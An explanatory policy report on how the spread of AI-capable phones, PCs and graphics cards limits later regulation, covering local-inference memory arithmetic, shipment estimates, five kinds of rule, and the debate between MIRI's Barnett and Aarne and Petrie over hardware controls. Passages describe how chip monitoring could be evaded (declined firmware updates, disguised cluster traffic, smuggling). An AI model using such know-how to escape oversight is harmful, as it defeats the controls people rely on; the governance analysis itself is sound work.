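# How consumer devices that can run AI models limit later regulation

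## Which consumer devices run AI models, and what rules could reach them

An AI-capable device is a phone, laptop, desktop computer or graphics card with the memory and processing speed to run a useful AI model by itself. Manufacturers have shipped hundreds of millions of these devices since 2023, many of them to people who simply needed a new phone or computer. Governments have not yet decided whether to restrict what private owners may do with them. The longer they wait, the larger the installed base (the number of these devices in use) becomes. If a government later judged some private uses of AI too dangerous, it could not easily recall or alter the devices, and owners and manufacturers would have reasons to object.

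Most AI regulation so far applies to the data centres where companies train large models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main instruments. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An American executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. The British approach is looser but uses similar numbers. These instruments do not cover what happens when someone runs the finished model, which takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a few.

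### Running a model at home

A model of the kind behind chatbots is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusted during training. Running the finished model is called inference. The processor combines the user's text with the weights to compute the next fragment of a word (a token), adds it to the text and repeats the process. For most people this happens in a provider's data centre, and only the prompt and the answer cross the network. In local inference, the user's own device does all the computation. This requires an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, copy and run. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their best models behind cloud subscriptions, according to *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, so the models people run at home are mostly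 those of Chinese developers and the smaller ones that American companies choose to publish.

Memory usually determines whether a machine can run a given model. The processor reads billions of weights to produce each token, and must do so several times a second for the answer to appear at a tolerable pace. Disks are far too slow for that, so the weights have to sit in fast memory next to the processor. On an ordinary gaming PC, the model has to fit in the graphics card's own memory, as Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia RTX Spark* (2026) explains. On Apple's laptops, the main processor and the graphics chip share one pool of memory, which holds up to 128 GB in the most expensive versions. Windows laptops with the same arrangement, built on Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, went on sale in October 2026.

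The size of the weights follows from two numbers, and the division by eight is there because a byte has eight bits:

memory for weights (in bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Hobbyists and companies round the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization, and 4 bits has become the usual setting at home. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB, compared with 60 GB at 16 bits. A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits needs 500 GB, which would fill the memory of about 21 gaming cards with 24 GB each, or four of the largest consumer laptops.

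The formula gives a minimum. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the main website for sharing open models, lists a 27-billion-parameter model at 15 GB and a 31-billion one at 17 GB, both at 4 bits, which is about a tenth more than the formula gives. The conversation also takes up memory, and takes more as it gets longer. So a 30-billion-parameter model fits easily on a 24 GB card but does not really fit on a 16 GB one. The rounding lowers quality slightly; the article puts the loss at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks on which the best model for a 128 GB laptop scored 47 in May 2026.

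Speed also depends on memory. If the processor must read every weight for every token, its reading speed limits how many tokens it can produce per second. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies about 40 GB, so a laptop that reads 546 GB a second cannot exceed 13 or 14 tokens a second. In practice such laptops managed 8 to 12. Since 2025 developers have eased this limit with "mixture of experts" designs, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and it ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. All 63 GB of the model still had to be in memory, so these designs do not reduce the memory capacity a device needs.

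Heavier compression lets a device hold a larger model, but the largest open models are still too big for consumer laptops. One volunteer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters would still need about 285 GB. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, about eight times what the largest consumer laptop holds. Nvidia's DGX Station for Windows is a deskside computer for models of up to one trillion parameters, according to Channel Dive (2026), but Jon Peddie Research thinks only a corporation could justify buying one. For now, then, consumer equipment can run roughly the second tier of open models, while the first tier needs business equipment. The second tier is not far behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that one top gaming card runs models equal to the best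 in the world 6 to 12 months earlier.

### How many devices, and in what sense

Marketing departments have used a different measure. Gartner (2024), a market research firm, counts as an "AI PC" any PC with an embedded neural processing unit (NPU), a small processor that does AI models' arithmetic at low power. Microsoft's stricter Copilot+ label of 2024 required 16 GB of memory and an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). A PC with 16 GB cannot hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, because the operating system and open programs share that memory. A desktop with a 24 GB graphics card can hold one easily, but Gartner does not count it as an AI PC if it has no NPU.

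The NPU has mattered less than its promoters hoped. IDC reports that few developers wrote software for it, and that Nvidia and Microsoft launched RTX Spark without mentioning it, promoting the graphics chip and memory instead. In *Agents at the Edge*, IDC analysts Mainelli and Ma (2026) concluded that the first wave of AI hardware had moved little inference off the cloud. By September 2026, Microsoft and Qualcomm had dropped the Copilot+ name from new devices, and Microsoft was selling a Surface laptop with 8 GB of memory, half the Copilot+ minimum.

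Even so, manufacturers have shipped many PCs marketed as AI PCs. By Gartner's figures, they shipped about 21 million in 2023 and 43 million in 2024. Gartner (2025) then projected 77.8 million for 2025, or 31% of all PCs, and 143 million for 2026. Its forecasts have tended to be too high. A year earlier, it had expected 114 million for 2025. It also made the 2026 forecast before the PC market began to shrink. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), of IDC, found that PC shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 4.9% lower than a year earlier. Hsiao (2026) reports that AI PCs are still gaining share, at least at Intel. Counting Gartner's projection for 2025, shipments from 2023 to 2025 total roughly 140 million. If 2026 shipments matched those of 2025, the total would pass 200 million by the end of 2026, and nearly all of those machines would be new enough to still be in use.

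The totals vary with the definition. Counterpoint Research's *AI-Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* classifies PCs by computing performance and puts its "AI-advanced" class at about 59% of 2026 shipments. In late 2025, *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, estimated that people and businesses in the United States held 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators.

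Phones are more numerous and hold smaller models. Cumulative shipments of GenAI smartphones passed 500 million in the third quarter of 2025, less than two years after the first such phones appeared, according to Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025), which projected a billion by the third quarter of 2026. A later forecast fits that projection. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts these phones at 45% of an expected 1.08 billion shipments, or close to 490 million. Owners now keep a phone for nearly four years, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*, so most of the billion should still be in use. Memory limits which phones can run models, as it does for PCs. Counterpoint Research says the extra memory for model weights keeps these phones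 above $400 wholesale. It also sees a clear gap between the number of phones that have the capability and the number whose owners regularly use it.

The best public evidence on devices that can run a capable model in the stronger sense is the monthly hardware survey of users of Steam, Valve's game store. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 36% of surveyed players had a graphics card with 16 GB or more of memory, and 47% had 8 GB or less. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that 25.9% had exactly 16 GB and 5.43% had 24 GB. About one player in ten therefore has more than 16 GB and can hold a 30-billion-parameter model with room to spare. A card with exactly 16 GB can still hold Google's Gemma 4 26B, which takes up 14 GB at 4 bits and scores 31 on the index where the best laptop model scores 47.

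The trend in that survey is less reliable than its latest figures. TechRadar reports that the 16 GB share nearly quadrupled in under a year, from 6.8% in August 2025. But Notebookcheck (2026) reported that Valve had found and fixed errors in how Steam recorded graphics memory, without saying how much they had distorted earlier results, so some of the increase may be a correction. The survey also covers people who play games, and it gives shares rather than numbers of machines. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the installed base in the hundreds of millions in the company's keynote (NVIDIA (2026)), but that total built up over twenty years and includes many cards with little memory.

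Devices can also become AI-capable after their owners have bought them. Over 250 million existing phones gained some generative features through operating-system updates, by Counterpoint Research's count. Hugging Face's article tracks the best open-weight model that would run on Apple's top laptop, whose memory stayed at 128 GB throughout, and the score rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. A legal definition based on hardware sorts devices by what the models of its own day require, and a machine that falls safely below the line in one year may run something above it two years later. The corporate stock is moving the same way. Gartner expects 70% of corporate PCs to be able to do some generative AI work locally by 2030, as reported in TechRadar's *Could now finally be a good time to buy an AI PC?*

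### Five kinds of rule

A government worried about private use of AI could regulate five things, which differ in what the authorities must be able to reach to enforce the rules.

| Rule on | Whom it binds | Access to devices already sold |
|---|---|---|
| New sales | Makers, importers, shops | None |
| Possession | Owners | Yes: the authorities must find the device, or the owner must come forward |
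| Distributing models | Developers, websites that host models | None |
| Uses | Users, and companies that run models for them | None to punish a use afterwards; yes to watch or block it on the device |
| Joining devices into clusters | Whoever operates the cluster | Usually none, but some view of premises or network traffic |

A rule on new sales applies only to devices made or sold after a given date. It might cap memory, require a built-in control or restrict who may buy. For specialised AI chips, Barnett recommends a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports the chip's location, as well as limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing over the network instead. Such rules normally exempt whatever people lawfully owned before the rule took effect (grandfathering), so they change the installed base only as fast as people replace their machines. Unlike the other four kinds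 of rule, they can change how reachable future devices will be. If new chips must support attestation (a signed statement by a device about its hardware and the software it is running, which another party can check), a later government can build further rules on that. If the chips shipped without it, the later government depends on the manufacturer still being able to change them through firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware and that its maker usually supplies and signs.

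A rule on possession also covers devices people already own. It could require owners to register their devices, obtain a licence or surrender them. Enforcing any of these requirements depends on knowing who owns each device, and sellers' records don't show who owns a graphics card after it is resold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of built-in controls for AI chips, judged that recalling the existing stock of uncontrolled consumer graphics cards would likely be impractical.

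Rules on distributing models apply to the model files rather than the hardware. A state can forbid a developer to publish weights, or a hosting site to offer them, without entering anyone's home. For models not yet released, this may be the most effective of the five kinds of rule. It does little about models already released, since a 15 GB file fits on a cheap memory stick. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem even for a model that never left its developer. A distribution ban therefore works only on models released after it, and each strong open model released before then adds to those it cannot reach.

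How rules on the use of AI models can be enforced depends on whether a company stands between the user and the model. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the moment of inference, and found that fifteen already use technology in commercial production. A provider can check who its customers are, keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. Ansari rates the mechanisms on evidence from commercial services and treats consumer hardware and independently run open-weight models as gaps in their coverage, because no third party sees a request to a model running locally. The law can still punish a fraud or an attack planned with a local model, and the police need no special access to the computer until they have a suspect. Preventing such uses in advance would require something on the device to observe or refuse them.

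The last kind of rule applies to groups of devices working together. Barnett's proposed regime would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, while leaving smaller clusters alone. Many home computers joined over the internet might count as a cluster. Training a model this way has been hard because the machines must exchange enormous amounts of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes a combination of techniques that cuts this traffic about a hundredfold, and another method that splits the model between machines so that cards with little memory can take part. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns such projects produce, but concedes that competent operators might disguise them. A government could also cap the total memory of any unmonitored cluster. That works for cards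 in one room, where an inspector can count them, but much less well for cards spread across a thousand homes.

### Lock-in, foreclosure and the Collingridge dilemma

Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice makes a later change much harder than it would have been at the start. Foreclosure is the extreme case, in which the change is no longer possible without unacceptable burdens. Which burdens are acceptable depends on the danger. A compulsory recall of graphics cards would be absurd as a remedy for spam, but a government might attempt one to stop the spread of a biological weapon. Whether the installed base forecloses a rule therefore has to be judged separately for each rule, with a particular threat in mind.

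Barnett grades the ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Losing track of existing AI hardware is "difficult" to reverse, while the release of a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible". On this grading, the spread of hardware mostly produces lock-in, and the spread of model weights comes close to foreclosure. But Barnett adds that hardware could proliferate so widely that its spread would be irreversible in effect.

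A stock of devices could produce either state in two ways. The first is technical. A device may have no mechanism for enforcing a rule, its manufacturer may be unable to add one, and its location may be unknown. Neither a change in public opinion nor a unanimous parliament would remove these obstacles. They can vary greatly between devices, from a phone that accepts only its maker's software to a desktop that its owner assembled from parts.

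The second way these devices can limit later regulation is by creating constituencies, people or firms that gain from the present arrangement and will act to keep it. A rule may then be enforceable, but no government is willing to pass it. Makers of PCs and graphics cards are one constituency, and companies that come to depend on local inference would be another. IDC's main argument for local inference is that software agents working all day run up cloud charges that firms will not want to pay. Governments can also gain an interest in keeping the devices unrestricted. Dunnmon and colleagues urge the United States to treat its household computers as a strategic asset, with tax breaks for companies that move inference onto them, and estimate that this would add 30 to 40% to the country's usable inference capacity. A government that took this advice would be paying to enlarge the stock of devices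 it might later want to restrict. As of 2026, far fewer people care about local AI than own devices that can run it, since many buyers got the capability by accident. But a rule on possession would also affect people who bought the same graphics cards to play games, and they may object just as loudly.

The two routes can reinforce each other. Owners who fear later restrictions have a reason to prefer hardware without built-in controls, and manufacturers have a reason to sell it to them. The next government then has fewer technical means of enforcing rules and faces more opponents.

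David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can steer it easily but does not know which of its effects will matter. By the time its harms are plain, industries, habits and other technologies have come to depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. AI-capable devices make the effects harder than usual to predict, because what a laptop can do two years after its sale may depend on models that had not been released when it was sold.

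Collingridge advised societies to favour decisions they can correct later, rather than act early on a guess or try to forecast better. *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that governments should improve their ability to respond to many possible futures without yet choosing which rules to adopt. For AI-capable devices, the most useful preparations would be those that keep the devices within reach of later rules, such as better records of who buys hardware in bulk, or controls in new chips that stay dormant until a legislature decides to use them. By Collingridge's reasoning, the case for dormant controls is hardest to make now, because people would have to accept them in their own computers before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

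## The view that spreading devices close off later restrictions

Some researchers think a government that waits for that demonstration will act too late. Barnett makes the fullest case for this in *The Closing Window*, written for a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose policy team has proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Barnett asks whether governments could still stop such development if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either.

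Applied to consumer devices, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, including a dangerous ability.
2. Eventually they will need no more than the hardware in ordinary homes and offices.
3. Governments cannot recall that hardware or monitor what its owners do with it.
4. The option to restrict dangerous AI therefore expires, whether or not governments have made up their minds.

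Barnett writes mostly about data-centre chips and mentions home devices as the end point of a trend. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, rules that rely on tracking computing power would probably become unworkable.

### Why dangerous abilities get cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why AI capabilities spread. Chips deliver more computation per dollar over time, and better algorithms get more out of each computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance, and everyone, including the largest companies, gets more performance for the same money. The largest companies will therefore probably discover a dangerous ability first, and others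 will reach it later.

One might reply that home users would always be behind, because the leaders keep moving. Whether that matters depends on the kind of danger, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed mathematically. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer has effective computing power C, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. A small developer's C grows by a factor *a* each year and a leader's by a larger factor *b*, both from a starting level C₀. The small developer catches up in the long run if

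P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

They proved that the gap always closes when performance has a ceiling. When it has none, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C, which is very slow. Chess engines illustrate both cases. The strongest engines may keep improving for a long time, but any cheap smartphone can already run one that beats the world champion.

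Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. When a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds little to the harm, and small developers will eventually reach that level. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power delay these dangers but do not permanently prevent them. Other dangers, such as attackers exploiting software flaws before defenders repair them, depend on staying ahead of an opponent, and there the leading developers may keep their advantage. The four-step argument is therefore strongest for biological weapons and similar threats.

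*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates how long leading AI developers keep their advantage over a developer who always spends $1,000 on training. It assumes that the leaders' spending grows about 3.6 times a year, and that better chips and algorithms give both sides 3.9 times as much for their money each year. In this model, the leaders' advantage at predicting text peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a leading budget, then shrinks. With an older estimate of how prediction improves with computing power, the peak comes after about ten years. The paper calls the period of advantage a "governance window", because a regulator then has only a few large companies to deal with.

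### How fast the requirement falls

Barnett quotes estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low and high figures measure different things. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a factor of about 3 by fitting a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

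The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, which studies how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the training computation used to reach that score, and fitted a line to them. The yearly fall in computation ranged from about 2 times at one score to 30,000 times at another. The median was 16, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was about 60. Scher's own forecast is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

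On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two wasteful models had driven the result. Scher removed them, the result fell from 60× to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress and forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year.

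Anson Ho, who co-led the study behind the lower figure, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because developers publish so little about their training runs.

Progress at the frontier has sped up since Ho wrote. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), records how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This trend does not separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs, so it cannot replace any of the yearly rates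 above, but it makes the lowest of them harder to rely on as a forecast.

### From 10,000 chips to one

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 data-centre chips today, the lower of Barnett's two figures for a leading model. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the number of chips needed after t years is 10,000 ÷ rᵗ. It reaches one when

t = log 10,000 ÷ log r

| Yearly fall (r) | Source of the estimate | Years until one chip is enough |
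|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 8.4 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 4.0 |
| 20 times | MIRI, forecast | 3.1 |
| 60 times | MIRI, upper estimate | 2.2 |

Barnett's higher starting figure of 100,000 chips adds about two years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest. These figures assume that the rate stays constant and that the run on one chip takes as long as the run on 10,000. An owner willing to wait a year instead of three months would need a quarter of the computing power, which brings the date forward by 15 months at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest. The table also assumes that chips don't improve. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, the estimate at the slowest rate would fall from 8.4 years to 6.4.

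The assumption most likely to fail is that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by replacing the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, but for small runs they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as the run gets larger, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's chatbots use. If future improvements follow this pattern, each one will help less as the run shrinks towards a single chip. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the computation needed would take 22 years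 to fall 10,000-fold.

That estimate is probably too slow for a home training run. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, whereas one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre AI chip, can perform nearly 10²² in three months. Epoch AI calculates that the same results imply a 2.23-fold fall each year for runs of 10²³ operations, which would put the date about 11 years away. It also notes that the experiments exclude improvements in training data, which may account for much of recent progress. Ho and colleagues allowed for gains that grow with scale in their own statistical model and found the effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, and works through an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough computing power to use them.

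Another weakness of the fastest rates is that developers who catch up quickly often do so by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's performance with about 3% of the training computation. Someone at home can copy a dangerous model this way only if it already exists and they can obtain its outputs. If a government had prevented anyone from training such a model, there would be no outputs to train on, and progress at home would be slower than Scher's figures suggest. The two-year date therefore applies only if someone elsewhere has already trained the dangerous model despite the restriction.

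Memory could also delay home training, because a training run needs room for the model's weights and the calculations that update them, and a consumer card has less memory than an H100. Companies may also keep their best methods and data secret. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that secrecy only postpones home training as long as some progress remains public. But progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the slow rate. Another such invention could make the smooth curve useless as a warning.

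### Training a dangerous model and running one

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so a dangerous model could reach home computers long before anyone could train one there. Epoch AI estimates that the best models are only 6 to 12 months ahead of those that run on a top gaming card, while the training calculation gives a gap of at least two years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson explain why users on a fixed budget catch up faster at running models than at training them. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, they can run a model ten times larger. Under the usual rule for matching a model's size to its training, that larger model takes a hundred times more computation to train, but the user doesn't pay for the training.

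This quicker route requires a company or government to train the dangerous model and then publish its weights or lose them through theft or a leak. Rules on model distribution and developer security can still prevent this. Home training has no such checkpoint, because a device owner needs only data, software and published methods. For the next few years, the release of a dangerous open-weight model is the more urgent threat, while home training matters more for whether a restriction could last for decades.

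Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. The proposed regime would let people keep running today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If such a model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it, which would be far more intrusive and might be impossible.

Some abilities may stay out of reach of a home computer even with the right weights. A model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer or makes many attempts, and Barnett notes that a danger requiring enormous amounts of this computation might still need a large cluster. But running a model for longer can also make up for less training, which helps someone with little computing power for training. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into a model that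 answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length when used. Someone with one home computer would then wait much longer for each answer.

### Can governments monitor home computers?

The claim that governments cannot monitor home computers is the least settled part of the argument. Scher and colleagues, four MIRI researchers including Barnett, discuss it in their draft treaty, which would let small groups of chips run unmonitored, up to the capacity of 16 H100s. If algorithms improve threefold a year, inspectors would have to cut that limit to a third each year to keep the same assurance, and it would reach a single H100 after two and a half years. After that, they write, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too. They leave open whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked.

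Their arguments about data-centre chips suggest why it would be hard. With present technology, inspectors must know where a chip is and have physical access to it to verify what it is doing. A remote check that depends on new firmware fails if the owner declines the update. Monitoring only new chips is not enough, because the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. These problems are greater with hundreds of millions of home devices. But the arguments concern high assurance, the standard that rival states would demand of each other in a treaty to prevent human extinction. A government content to catch most violations, or to make them expensive, could accept much weaker monitoring.

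Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a treaty that would restrict research into more efficient AI algorithms, so that home computers would never become powerful enough to need monitoring. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. If the ban worked, the number of devices in use could keep growing without closing off the restriction they care about most, but if it failed, a rule limited to data centres would gradually stop working even without further sales of graphics cards.

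### Other ways to lose control

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades how reversible each one is. Home devices are a small part of this account.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring on their chips |
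| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training computation | Training spread across many sites; failure of restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; shifts in world power | AI companies' influence; states refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

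All five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or models. A state can track down hidden chips at great expense, but it cannot make people forget an algorithm. This weakens the argument that hardware sales alone close off later restrictions. The chips matter because they determine what people can do with the knowledge once it has spread.

The developments also make one another worse. As algorithms improve, each untracked chip becomes more useful to someone evading the rules. If states refuse inspection, chips become harder to track and restrictions on research may fail. Interviewing researchers would achieve little if AI systems were doing the research. It is easier to recover when owners learn to defeat monitoring, because rival states could agree to switch chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of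 using AI in the meantime.

Barnett thinks a ban that let people keep using existing models would meet less political resistance from groups that come to depend on AI. A war between the United States and China would be a harder obstacle, because a global restriction needs both countries and neither would trust the other's inspectors.

### What Barnett would do first

Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first dangerous enough to matter. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while the measures impose little burden. But this reasoning does not establish when to act. It would have given a government the same grounds for urgency in 2020 as in 2026, so the case for any particular measure has to rest on the burdens it would impose and what it would preserve.

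Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation:

- **Finding existing AI chips.** Governments would identify stockpiles at home and abroad and act against smuggling, alongside the location reporting for new chips.
- **Keeping chip production concentrated.** Export controls would keep the machines that make advanced chips out of countries unlikely to accept later inspections.
- **Developing ways to monitor chips.** Governments would fund or require tools that can tell training from ordinary use and that hold up against attack by a state.
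- **Watching what AI can do.** Developers would report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware, with legal protection for whistleblowers and possibly inspectors stationed on site.
- **Talking to rivals.** The United States and China would begin by sharing information such as the locations of large data centres.

These steps are easier to adopt than controls on people's own computers because the costs would fall mainly on chip makers, AI companies and governments. They would do little about graphics cards already in homes, and none of them slows the improvement in algorithms that would make those cards dangerous. Reporting on AI abilities would at least let a government see how fast the danger was approaching. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect powerful models to become as common as computers. They suggest that regulators may eventually have to turn from computing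 power to data, algorithms and new research, where a rule would bind researchers and developers instead of device owners.

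## The view that personal devices can be left out of the rules

Scher and colleagues expect home computers to become dangerous eventually if algorithms keep improving, yet their draft treaty would leave nearly all of them unregulated. So would two other detailed plans for controlling AI hardware. One would build controls into data-centre chips, and the other, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes a deal between the United States and China. All three would regulate the places where thousands of specialised chips work together, because nobody can yet build the strongest models anywhere else. They differ on what should happen if a dangerous model reaches a home computer anyway.

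### Built-in controls for data-centre chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in *Part III* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. An AI chip with this feature would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. An international body would oversee the chips' production, keep a register of them and send inspectors to random sites.

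Gaming cards are hard to fit into this scheme. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically weaker at AI work than its data-centre chips, and are arguably better value. Governments could ban their sale to consumers, register them or exempt them. Aarne and Petrie think an exemption would probably be enough if governments made some effort to keep the cards from being useful in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.

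Aarne and Petrie think the most powerful models are the most likely source of international danger, and they doubt that anyone will ever train one on a large number of home computers. They mean powerful relative to the best models of the time, so home users might still train a model that would count as powerful today. Any register of data-centre chips would also have gaps, which they hope to shrink until the missing chips matter about as little as consumer hardware does.

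A government or large company could try to evade the rules by buying gaming cards in bulk. Aarne and Petrie expect that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would quickly notice the purchases, and they doubt that enough gaming cards exist for such a project. Purchases would be more conspicuous if one buyer took a larger share of the supply. If doubts remained, inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

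The record of chip smuggling makes this less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so outsiders did notice the trade, but they didn't stop it or learn its size. Inspectors with a register would have a better chance than customs officers had.

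A shortage of consumer hardware would not necessarily prevent hoarding either. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, 660,000 H100s have the capacity of 2 to 6.6 million home PCs, or about 1 to 3% of the roughly 250 million that manufacturers ship in a year. The PCs would be much less useful to the buyer than real H100s, because each has little memory and they exchange data slowly. That inefficiency is probably a better safeguard than the limited supply of cards.

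Aarne and Petrie would not restrict new gaming cards even if small amounts of computing power turned out to be a serious threat. Governments could not practically recall the uncontrolled cards already sold, and an attacker could use one of those. Limits on new cards would therefore burden trade and ordinary buyers while barely hindering attackers. Police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, would have to catch the attackers instead.

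Barnett sees the difficulty of recalling devices as a reason to act early, while Aarne and Petrie see it as a reason not to act later. Aarne and Petrie's argument works if the cards already sold are good enough for the attacker's purpose. Someone who needs one 24 GB card will be able to find one second-hand for years. But if a dangerous model needed several hundred gigabytes of memory, hardly any consumer device sold so far could run it, and a limit on the memory of new devices would still make a difference until developers fitted the same ability into a smaller model.

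### A limit of 16 H100s

The draft treaty would require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

*Article II*, a version of the treaty's definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have inspectors add up the capacity of all the AI chips in one place, along with chips elsewhere that have a fast enough connection or work together on the same task. The definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it, so gaming cards would presumably count. The treaty therefore has no exemption for consumer devices, and households fall outside its limits because they own too little hardware.

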